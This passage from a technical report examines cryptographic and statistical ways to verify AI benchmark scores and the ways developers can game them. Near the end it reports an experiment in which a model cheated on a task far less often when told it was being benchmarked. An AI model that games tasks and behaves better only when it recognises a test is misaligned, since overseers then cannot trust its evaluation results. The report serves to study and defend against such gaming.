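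Scores that depend on outside tools are harder to prove. South and colleagues tried nanoGPT on part of HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs. Readers can run the programs themselves if the developer publishes them. Otherwise, the developer would also have to prove that it ran each program correctly and got the stated result. A web search can't be proved this way, because nobody can recompute what a website contained when the search was made. A dishonest developer could put the answer to a question in a fake search result, and the proof that the model produced that answer would still be valid. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to supply a fixed collection of web pages or get an independent party to sign each search result. For an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, an enclave seems far more practical than a zero-knowledge proof.

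### Proof speeds in 2026

Much of the recent progress comes from proving a whole reply at once. A language model generates one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass, so the prover runs the question and the completed reply through the model together. At each position in the reply, the circuit checks that the model would have produced the token that appears there. Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so this confirms the same reply without a separate proof for every token.

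Polyhedra's *zkPyTorch* uses this method. The company reports that proving takes about 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published speeds, finds the same figure in the team's preprint but notes that the preprint doesn't describe the experimental set-up. Polyhedra also reports that the quantised model's outputs are 99.32% similar to the original's, but a small numerical difference can change one token, which can change the rest of the answer. The certified score therefore belongs to the quantised model, which may not be the one customers use.

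*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving speeds of 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, and up to 1,855 when many machines share the work. Lagrange Labs, the company behind the system, gives lower speeds in its repository. On a single server with 24 cores and 504 GB of memory, proving 512 tokens took 7.6 minutes for GPT-2 and 19 minutes for Gemma 3.

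Two systems announced since August 2026 are much faster and handle much larger models. One comes from Attestable, which Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* describes as an Israeli start-up that three mathematicians founded in 2025. According to noze, Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU with one 16,000-token text, and 77 with four 4,000-token texts. Checking a proof took less than a second.

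Attestable calls these alpha results and states two limits. The system handles at most 16,000 tokens at once, a sixteenth of the model's context window, and it rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. According to noze, the company hasn't named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders rerun the tests. The speeds may well be accurate, but outsiders can't yet judge the more important question of whether the proofs are secure.

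The other system, FlashProve, is open source, so outsiders can examine it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented it on 2 November as a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes the team's test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. A single H100 is enough because the work grows with the number of active parameters and the weights stream in from the main computer's memory. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. The system then takes about 221 seconds to prove each batch of 24 requests, or 111 tokens per second. Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens.

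| System | Model | Hardware for proving | Speed | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | nanoGPT, 0.25 million parameters | Processor only | 2,781 s per token | 0.7 MB | 2.69 s |
| zkPyTorch, 2025 | Llama-3 8B | One processor core | 150 s per token | – | – |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 | 24 cores, 504 GB of memory | 0.45 tokens per second | 27 MiB | 4.3 s |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53–77 tokens per second | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s |
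| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100, 24 cores, about 290 GB of memory | 111 tokens per second | 18.78 MB | 17 s |

The rows differ in hardware, model and length of text, so the ratios between them don't measure progress in the mathematics alone. All these models have public weights, so none of the tests put a developer's secret at risk.

### What a full benchmark would cost

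Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the model uses 500 tokens on each. At 150 seconds per token on one core, the proofs take

1,000 × 500 × 150 s = 75 million seconds ≈ 2.4 years

A thousand cores could finish in about 21 hours. But models that reason at length can use far more than 500 tokens per item. At 20,000 tokens, the total rises to 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years on one core.

At FlashProve's 111 tokens per second, the shorter test takes about 75 minutes on one GPU. The following table assumes that a processor core costs 5 cents an hour and an H100 costs $3:

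| Proof speed | 500 tokens per item | 20,000 tokens per item |
|---|---|---|
| 150 s per token on one core | 2.4 core-years, about $1,000 | 95 core-years, about $42,000 |
| 111 tokens per second on one H100 | 75 minutes, about $4 | 50 hours, about $150, if the system could handle such long texts |

The 75-minute estimate depends on FlashProve filling its batches efficiently. If every item takes up a full slot of 1,024 tokens, the test needs 42 batches and about 2.6 hours, which is still short. The 50-hour estimate is hypothetical, because a text of 20,000 tokens is about 20 times FlashProve's limit and also exceeds Attestable's. The real time would probably be longer, since a model compares each token with all the earlier ones and that part of the work grows with the square of the text's length.

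Computing cost is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse a proof for tests with short answers, but it may still be one for expensive runs. The First Proof organisers spent $117 on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. If proving that run also cost 70 to 95 times as much as the run itself, the proof would cost roughly $8,000 to $11,000.

Readers would also have to check the proofs. FlashProve proves each reply separately, so 1,000 items would produce about 19 GB of proofs. Checking one takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so a computer with 24 threads and enough memory could check them all in about 15 minutes. To publish only the score, the developer would also need a circuit that checks all 1,000 proofs and counts the correct answers, as in the design of South and colleagues. The published speeds don't include that step.

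## Scoring under encryption without trusted hardware

A developer that builds a zero-knowledge proof has to see the test items, and an enclave hides them only while its chip stays secure. Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption avoid both problems because the items stay scrambled throughout the calculation, but both methods are slow. An 8-billion-parameter model run this way takes from about ten seconds to a minute and a half to read one short question, and hours to write a 200-token reply.

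### One multiplication on secret shares

Suppose a prompt consists of the numbers 3 and 5, and a model has two weights, 2 and 4. The model's output is

3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26

The evaluator knows the prompt and the developer knows the weights. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. To share the 3 from its prompt, the evaluator picks a random number, 71, keeps it and sends the developer 32, because 71 + 32 = 103, which is 3 modulo 100. The developer learns nothing from the 32 alone, since the other share could turn it into any number from 0 to 99. The developer splits its weight of 2 in the same way.

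Adding shared numbers is easy, because each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying them is harder. The product (71 + 32) × (57 + 45) contains 71 × 45, and the evaluator holds the 71 while the developer holds the 45. Donald Beaver's solution from 1991 uses random helper numbers a, b and c, where c = a × b. A third party called the dealer can hand out shares of them in advance without ever learning the prompt or the weights:

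| Number | Evaluator's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt number, 3 | 71 | 32 |
| First weight, 2 | 57 | 45 |
| a = 41 | 12 | 29 |
| b = 76 | 30 | 46 |
| c = 16 | 63 | 53 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of the 3, and its share of b from its share of the 2. The evaluator gets 59 and 27, and the developer gets 3 and 99. They send each other these results, so both learn d = 3 − a = 62 and e = 2 − b = 26. This gives nothing away, because neither party knows a or b. They then use

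3 × 2 = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

Each party computes its part of the right-hand side from its own shares, and only the evaluator adds d × e. The evaluator gets 47 and the developer gets 59, which add up to 106 and reduce to 6 under the modulus.

They keep the 6 split and multiply 5 by 4 with fresh helper numbers, which might leave them with shares of 81 and 39. The evaluator adds 47 and 81 to get 28, and the developer adds 59 and 39 to get 98. They exchange these shares only now, and find 28 + 98 = 126, or 26. In a benchmark, they would continue through every layer and the grading, and rebuild only the number of correct answers.

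### Why non-linear steps dominate

The parties can do all the multiplications in a large matrix product with one exchange of messages. Steps such as max(0, x) are much harder. If the numbers 50 to 99 stand for negative values, then shares of 71 and 32 stand for 3, while shares of 71 and 20 stand for −9. The evaluator holds 71 in both cases, so it can't tell whether to replace the number with zero. The parties have to find the sign through a joint comparison, traditionally by working through the digits in several more exchanges.

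Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They explain that matrix multiplication takes most of the time in ordinary inference, but non-linear steps such as softmax use most of the resources in private inference.

The fastest recent systems use function secret sharing. To answer a question such as "is x negative?", the parties reveal x plus a random mask, and each uses a one-time key from the dealer to turn the masked number into a share of the answer. This requires fewer messages but very large keys. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) streamlined these steps in an earlier system called Sigma. On BERT-base, a text classifier with 110 million parameters, the targeted steps fell from 56% of the running time to 42%.

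Encrypted scoring is still slow when the machines are far apart. One pass through BERT-base took 1.15 seconds on two GPUs with a very fast link, and Ma and colleagues project 9.9 seconds for a slower network with a 4-millisecond round trip. Their figures imply about 1,100 rounds of messages. Between Europe and America, where a round trip takes about 80 milliseconds, network delay alone would take about a minute and a half per item.

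### Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, the developer does the whole calculation alone, on numbers it can't read. In a toy version, the evaluator chooses a secret number, 1,009, and hides each prompt number by adding a random multiple of it:

3 + 57 × 1,009 = 57,516

5 + 83 × 1,009 = 83,752

The developer applies its weights to the hidden numbers:

2 × 57,516 + 4 × 83,752 = 450,040

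The evaluator divides this by 1,009 and gets a remainder of 26. No messages passed between them during the calculation, and the weights stayed on the developer's machine.

This toy scheme is easy to break. Real schemes also add a small random error to each encrypted number, and a number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the developer has to refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which offers only approximate addition and multiplication. The developer therefore has to replace softmax and similar functions with polynomials, which require many multiplications in a row, so non-linear steps are slow here too. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), each layer of Llama-3-8B took 3.02 seconds per generated token, including 1.78 seconds of bootstrapping.

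### TRUCE: five ways to run a private benchmark

In 2024 Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, an open-source platform on which a developer and an evaluator can agree to a test and publish the result on a leaderboard. It offers five routes, which differ in whom the parties have to trust:

| Route | Who can read the items | Who can read the weights | Whom the parties trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model behind its own interface | Evaluator and developer | Developer | The developer, not to train on the items |
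| The evaluator runs an open-weight model | Evaluator | Everyone | The evaluator, to run the test correctly |
| A third party runs the model on the test | Evaluator and third party | Developer and third party | The third party, with both secrets |
| Enclave | Evaluator | Developer | The hardware and the software inside it |
| EzPC, a system for secure multi-party computation | Evaluator | Developer, though both know the architecture | Both parties, to follow the protocol |

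The team timed the last three routes on public models and datasets. It used cloud machines with one H100 GPU each, and for EzPC it connected two of them at 24 gigabits per second. The times for language models are averages over ten texts of 100 tokens:

| Model and test | Items | Third party's machine | Enclave | EzPC | Data per item with EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on ImageNet (image recognition) | 10,000 | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 0.33 s | 0.3 GB |
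| BERT-base on SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1.32 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata on IndicXNLI (logical inference in Indian languages) | 5,010 | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 12.2 s | 15 GB |
| Llama-2-7B on LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 5,153 | 53.0 ms | 53.5 ms | 12.3 s | 39 GB |

The enclave added between 1% and 18% to the running time. EzPC was roughly 230 to 1,460 times slower than the third party's machine. At these speeds, the whole Llama test would take under five minutes in an enclave and almost 18 hours with EzPC. EzPC would also move 199 terabytes of data, which alone would take between 9 and 18 days over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection, depending on how evenly the traffic divides between the two directions.

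Rajore and colleagues call EzPC's overhead "tractable", which seems fair for the two small classifiers, but the table is too favourable for the language models. The times are so short that they must cover a single pass through the text rather than a written reply. EzPC ran on Sigma, which relies on a trusted third party to create the keys, as Cheng, Xia and colleagues point out in *Mosformer* (2025). The data totals also seem to leave out those keys. For BERT-base, Ma and colleagues measured 18 gigabytes of Sigma keys per run, more than 20 times the 0.8 gigabytes in the table.

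### What 500 items would cost in 2026

Since then, homomorphic encryption has improved the most. In 2025 a leading system needed 602 seconds to run BERT-base on one A100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU and 4.9 seconds on eight H100s.

The next table lists some of the best results for larger models, along with PUMA, a 2023 system still used as a reference point. The last column is based on either one pass per item, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer, or a 200-token reply.

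| System | Model and hardware | Speed | Data exchanged and network | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS, Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, two GPUs | 10.6 s to read 64 tokens | 160 GB of keys per pass, plus messages; very fast link | 1.5 hours and 80 TB of keys, one pass each |
| TurboFHE, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one RTX PRO 6000 | 85 s to read 128 tokens | Encrypted question and result; network not timed | 12 hours, one pass each |
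| PUMA, as listed by Das and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, three servers | 164 s per generated token | 2.1 GB per token; 20 gigabits per second | 190 days and 210 TB, 200 tokens each |
| Cachemir, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one A100 | 97 s per generated token | Encrypted question and result; network not timed | 112 days, 200 tokens each |
| Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 4090s | 33 s per generated token | Encrypted question and result; network not timed | 38 days, 200 tokens each |

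At $3 per GPU-hour, scoring 500 multiple-choice items would cost about $9 with FuseFSS and $36 with TurboFHE. The FuseFSS figure excludes the keys, which would take almost 18 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. With Cachemir, 200-token replies would cost about $8,000. More machines could work on different items at once, but that wouldn't lower the cost. If the model reasoned for 20,000 tokens per item, even Park and colleagues' system would need about ten years on its eight GPUs.

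The rows don't form a ranking, because the systems protect different things. Park and colleagues encrypt only the last 128 of up to 4,096 input tokens, which would suit a test with long public instructions and a short secret question. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, and hiding them might add overhead. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found directly comparable results for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs.

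Most of the homomorphic timings also leave out the choice of the next token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents a system that makes this choice under encryption, so the evaluator doesn't have to take part between the question and the reply. With GPT-2 small, the system took 77 minutes to process the prompt and 9 minutes for each further token.

The approximations seem to change scores very little. On 13 combinations of model and task, Ma and colleagues found that scores differed from those under ordinary inference by at most 0.6 percentage points, or three items in 500.

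Model size is a bigger obstacle. According to Das and colleagues, the largest conventional model anyone has run with full cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they project that each token would take about two minutes to about four hours, depending on the protocol and without sharing the work across a batch of questions. Leading closed models are probably much larger.

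### When a party cheats

Most of these systems assume that the parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but may study everything they receive. Das and colleagues count 55 systems that make this assumption, four that withstand cheating, and three whose assumptions are unclear.

The toy example shows how little protection the weaker kind gives to a score. The developer ended up with a share of 98. If it sends 8 instead, the evaluator rebuilds 36 and has no way to notice. In a test of 500 items, the developer could add 50 to its share of the final count and turn 355 correct answers into 405. It could also enter the weights of a different model at the start. Neither trick reveals the items, because the developer still sees only random-looking numbers. (Some other departures from the rules can expose them, so secrecy isn't safe from a determined cheat either.)

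Homomorphic encryption has the same gap. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes servers that depart from the protocol. Such a server can't read the question, but it can answer it with a model that needs less compute.

A common defence is for the parties to hold shares of a tag for every shared number x. The tag is k × x, where k is a random number that neither party knows. To add 50 to x undetected, a developer would also have to add 50 × k to the tag, and it has almost no chance of guessing that amount if k is drawn from a large enough range.

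Such checks used to make systems much slower. Privformer, an earlier three-server system that withstands cheating, was about five times slower than a semi-honest one. Mosformer also uses three servers and tolerates cheating by one of them. Cheng, Xia and colleagues report that it runs 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than earlier systems with this protection, and that on BERT and GPT-2 it is faster than several semi-honest systems. The comparison with semi-honest systems leaves out key preparation, where Mosformer does much of its heavy work.

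An evaluator and a developer without a third server have fewer options. Cheng, Xia and colleagues described cheating-proof two-party inference for transformers, the type of network behind language models, as an open problem. In *LightShark*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) call Shark, a 2025 system, the state of the art for cheating-proof two-party machine learning. They adapt a method with smaller keys to provide the same protection.

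Even a protocol that withstands cheating only guarantees a correct calculation on whatever the parties enter. To show that the developer entered the promised weights, the protocol also has to compare them with a published commitment. If the commitment is a SHA-256 hash, the parties have to compute that hash jointly. An 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight fills 250 million blocks of 64 bytes, and each block takes more than 20,000 joint multiplications of single bits:

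250 million × 20,000 = 5 trillion

If each party sends two bits per multiplication, the total is 1.25 terabytes in each direction, not counting the tags. This is a lot, but the parties could do it once and reuse the shared weights for all 500 items. The FuseFSS keys for those items would take up 80 terabytes anyway. A hash designed for secure computation would require less data. None of the systems in the table includes this check.

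The messages exchanged during scoring convince only the parties who took part, and an evaluator and a developer who conspired could invent a matching set. The public therefore has to trust that at least one of the two is honest, unless they add a proof that anyone can check.

### Tests that are practical now

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, points out that all of these methods require the developer to take part. A willing developer could use them today for a small classifier, such as a content filter. FuseFSS would take about ten minutes to run 500 items through a model the size of BERT-base on a fast link, or just under half an hour on the slower local network that Ma and colleagues also consider. TurboFHE would take about two hours on one H100, but it would not need a dealer.

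Multiple-choice tests of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are feasible if the questions are short and the score is worth a day of computing. Tests with long written answers or agent tasks are not yet feasible, and enclaves suit them far better.

The parties can also run the model normally and protect only the final scoring step. Suppose the developer is allowed to see 500 four-option questions but not the answer key, and doesn't want to reveal its model's answers. The parties enter the answers and the key as secret shares, compare them and add up the matches. This takes only about 1,000 joint multiplications of single bits, so even a version that withstands cheating should finish within seconds. The developer learns the score without seeing the key. However, the developer would still need a zero-knowledge proof to show that the answers came from the model.

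## Tying a score to one particular model

Even a correct score can mislead if the tested model differs from the one customers use. A developer can test its full model and sell a compressed one, or give the tested model a better system prompt or more time to reason. It can also test many versions and publish only the best score.

### Many variants, one published score

The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test unreleased variants there in private and choose which scores to publish. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision. They also point out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the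 one the public could use. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta.)

Choosing the best score from several variants raises the reported score even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069 points. The gap is within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper's simulation of larger numbers of variants is less useful because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

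The same thing can happen on a hidden test. Suppose a developer has 27 variants, each with a true accuracy of 71%. On 500 items, chance alone moves a score by about 2 percentage points in either direction. If the variants' mistakes were independent, the best of the 27 would score about 75% on average. Similar variants tend to fail on the same items, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

A commitment to the winning model's weights doesn't reveal the other 26 attempts, so the evaluator has to disclose them. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards ban companies from withdrawing scores and limit each one to, for example, three private variants at a time. An evaluator could also publish a commitment to every variant before scoring it, which would make missing scores obvious.

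### What to commit to besides the weights

As the earlier example of worked solutions in the system prompt showed, a commitment to the weights alone isn't enough. The developer should also fix these:

| Component | How a change can affect the score |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and chat template, which marks each speaker's turn | The model receives a different sequence of tokens for the same question |
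| System prompt and other added text | It can contain hints or worked solutions |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | The model picks different tokens |
| Reasoning mode, length limit and number of attempts | More computing power can raise the score, as it did for the o3 preview |
| Numerical precision | Storing the weights with fewer bits can make the model less accurate |
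| Tools | A web search might find the answers |
| Safety filters | A filter can block harmful replies that the model would otherwise give |
| Serving software | Its default settings and rounding can change the replies |

The serving software can change a model's score a lot. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on five popular serving programs and a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and always had the model choose the most probable token. On a test of school mathematics, one small reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with a program called Ollama. Most differences were much smaller, and the ranking of the five models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to default settings, which users can correct, and partly to rounding.

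The developer can hash each component, put the hashes in a list and publish a salted hash of the list. Components that are easy to guess, such as the temperature setting, need their own salts. A developer that sells several configurations, such as a fast mode and a reasoning mode, can commit to each one and have the evaluator score them separately.

### Seeing the test before committing

A developer can also commit to a model that does well only on the test. Suppose the developer receives all 500 items with their answers, then commits to a program that stores those answers and replies "no" to every other question. The developer can give a valid zero-knowledge proof that this program scores 500 out of 500, even though the program is useless. A test score predicts performance on other questions only if the developer finalized the model without knowing the items.

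Luck and colleagues examined how this problem affects published schemes for certifying models. The workflow they criticise has four steps:

1. The evaluator gives the developer the test data, or uses a public dataset.
2. The developer commits to its model and, in some schemes, to its training data.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes, for instance with 95% accuracy, and the evaluator certifies the commitment.
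4. After the launch, the developer proves to each customer that the reply came from the certified model.

Customers can still get a bad model even if the commitment and both proofs work perfectly, because the developer sees the test data before committing to a model.

Their main example is an insurance company that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy test. It puts every test record into its training data with the correct label. It then surrounds each record with slightly altered copies labeled "deny", two for each feature in the data. With 1,000 records and 20 features, that makes 40,000 forged copies. The company uses the normal method to train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The tree is right on every test record and denies any claim that isn't almost identical to one of them. A proof of correct training wouldn't expose this,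 because the company did train the model correctly on the forged data.

Luck and colleagues tried versions of the attack on six standard datasets covering subjects such as employment and credit. In the most extreme case, a model scored over 99% on the test data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. A similar attack made an unfair model look fair. The model treated men and women almost equally on the test data, but on fresh data the gap between them was close to the maximum. Two common statistical tests comparing the forged training data with the test data failed to detect the attack.

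The attack was weaker on neural networks. On employment data, a network averaged 88.8% on the test and 69.8% on fresh data. Luck and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they didn't try language models. But Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, shows that a language model can also memorise a test without getting better at the subject.

Six of the nine published schemes reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. Three of those are vulnerable only if the evaluator uses a public dataset, an option their designers had suggested. One of the other three certifies that a model protects the privacy of the people in its training data. A developer can undermine that certificate without seeing any test data, by including several copies of a person's record. In all six schemes, the cryptography works but proves less than a reader would assume.

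The remedy for accuracy and fairness tests is to have the developer commit before it sees the items, as in a commit-and-reveal schedule. The evaluator then draws fresh items at random. The chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by δ or more is then at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of items. With 10,000 items, the chance of an error of 2 percentage points or more is below 0.1%. Halving the error to 1 point takes 40,000 items. With only 500 items, the same level of confidence gives a margin of about 9 points, so a score of 71% would mean a true accuracy between 62% and 80%.

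The formula assumes that the evaluator draws items at random from a large pool, but experts write many hidden tests by hand, so for those tests the margin is only a rough guide. The order of steps still matters just as much. If the evaluator sent the items through the developer's interface last year, a commitment to this year's model comes too late. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering new data for each audit, hiding the items with secure multi-party computation, or checking the model continuously on users' requests.

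### Checking the model that customers get

Customers may get a different model from the one tested, even if nobody intends it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions an evaluation of companies that served the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some companies matched the reference version's use of tools only 61–72% of the time. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that degraded replies for weeks before anyone found it.

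Attested serving, as in the Attestable Audits design described earlier, gives the most direct link between a score and a model, but the developer has to run its whole service in enclaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes an attested record for agencies that score grant applications with a language model. The record would cover the application, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the model.

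A developer can instead give customers zero-knowledge proofs that their replies came from the committed weights, but doing so for every reply would be expensive. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves work by proving only a random part of each calculation. The developer first commits to the intermediate results between successive chunks of the model, and a random draw then decides which chunks it has to prove. If b of M chunks are false and the draw selects s, all the false ones escape with probability

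C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

Suppose a model has 80 chunks and the check selects 8 at random. A cheaper model would probably make nearly every chunk false, so the check would catch it almost every time. A developer that ran the right model and falsified a single chunk would escape 90% of the time. Sampling is therefore better at catching routine substitution than at catching a change to one important reply.

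Statistical tests on replies need no cooperation from the provider, the company that runs the model for customers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for the provider's general settings, and counts the replies that still look odd. The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 apparently honest services. With 200 requests, one in ten of which went to another model, it detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 cases. In one case, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it never detected the substitution. The test needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

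Honest providers also change prompts, reasoning modes and other settings, which can look like model substitution. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested honest coding services that ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations. It wrongly accused 68.6% of the services when it compared them only with the default configuration, and 1.4% when it allowed for all nine. Some permitted changes affected the model's behaviour more than certain changes to its weights did. These tests would therefore be much fairer if developers published their permitted configurations.

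For closed models, Lu and colleagues take reference replies from the developer's own service. These can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that replaced the model everywhere after the evaluation. To detect such a replacement, the evaluator would need reference replies from the committed model, for instance from the enclave that ran the benchmark.

### Re-running a sample of requests

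A checker with access to the committed model can also repeat some customers' requests. If a provider sends 5% of requests to another model, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider mustn't know in advance which requests the checker will choose.

Randomness in the replies is a fairly easy problem to solve. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. Many serving programs then add random noise g and pick the token with the highest total:

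z = ℓ + T × g

where T is the temperature. The noise comes from a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce it. Suppose T is 1, "yes" gets 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1, and "no" gets 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. The provider should return "no". If it returned "yes", the gap is 0.2. Rounding can explain a few small gaps, but many large ones suggest a different model or different settings.

Rounding is harder to remove. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits:

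(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice. In the second, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then be completely different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different replies.

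A checker that required identical replies would wrongly flag many honest providers. Karvonen and colleagues instead feed the provider's reply into the reference model and check each token given the ones before it, so one early difference doesn't make the later tokens mismatch. In their tests on three open-weight models, over 98% of tokens matched. The method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from an honest one almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types, the standard version of the method couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature on one of the models.

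Benchmark scores seem less sensitive to rounding than individual replies are. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared a small model's output on two types of GPU, using identical requests. The tokens differed in about 58% of the calls, but accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. This suggests that rerunning a whole benchmark on another machine is a reasonable way to check a score, provided the software and settings are the same.

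Better software may make exact comparisons possible. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have recently adopted a method for producing repeatable replies. The method works only if the hardware stays the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs for linear layers, which account for most of a model's arithmetic. The model's other steps would also have to give identical results before a checker could demand identical replies from different machines.

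For a closed model, the checker would need the secret weights or an enclave that holds them. The provider would also have to keep the seeds and the requests, which may contain customers' private information.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently on the test than with customers, even with the same settings, because it can respond differently to prompts that look like a test. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

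This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is common, safety scores from tests that the model recognises will be too favourable. A proof of correct execution can't rule this out, because the committed model did produce those replies. Evaluators can make their test items look more like customers' requests, including the system prompt and the tools, but more capable models will probably be better at noticing the remaining differences.

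## Auditing a hidden test and limiting what its scores give away

If a test has wrong reference answers, its scores will be misleading even when the evaluator commits to the test, timestamps the hash properly and runs the right model in a flawless enclave. To find such faults, a person or program has to inspect the items without revealing too much of the test.

### Random audits

Suppose the evaluator has committed to 500 items in a Merkle tree, so it can open any of them alone. A random draw picks k items, the evaluator opens them, and an auditor inspects them. If a fraction f of the test is faulty, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty item is about

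1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of faulty items | 10 items opened | 30 items opened | 100 items opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |

An audit of 30 items will therefore probably expose a test that is 10% faulty, but will more likely than not miss one that is 2% faulty. To have a 95% chance of catching the second, the auditor would need to check about 130 of the 500 items. Checking that many is rarely worthwhile, because ten faulty items can move the score by at most 2 percentage points, about as much as chance does.

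The formula assumes the auditor recognises a faulty item. If the auditor notices only half the faults, the 96% in the table drops to 79%. This is a concern for difficult tests such as FrontierMath, where expert reviewers missed errors.

An auditor who inspects items one at a time also can't tell whether the evaluator chose them to favour one model. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate items, including 100 that only A solves and 100 that only B solves. If the evaluator drops the 100 that only B solves, A scores 67% on the remaining 900 and B scores 56%, even though every remaining item is sound. The auditor could detect this by writing new items to the same specification and checking whether A still leads, but would probably need at least a hundred of them.

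The evaluator must not draw the sample or be able to predict or influence the draw, because it could then keep faulty items out of the sample. If the draw came from a hash of the commitment, the evaluator could try new salts until the sample missed all the faults. With 10% of items faulty, about one salt in 24 would work. The auditor could draw the sample instead, but outsiders would have to trust that the two didn't collude. A better source is a public random value, such as one from drand, released after the commitment at a time the evaluator named in advance. Anyone can then recompute which items the evaluator had to open. If the evaluator refuses to open an item, the auditor should count it as faulty.

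### TRUCE's scheme for private datasets

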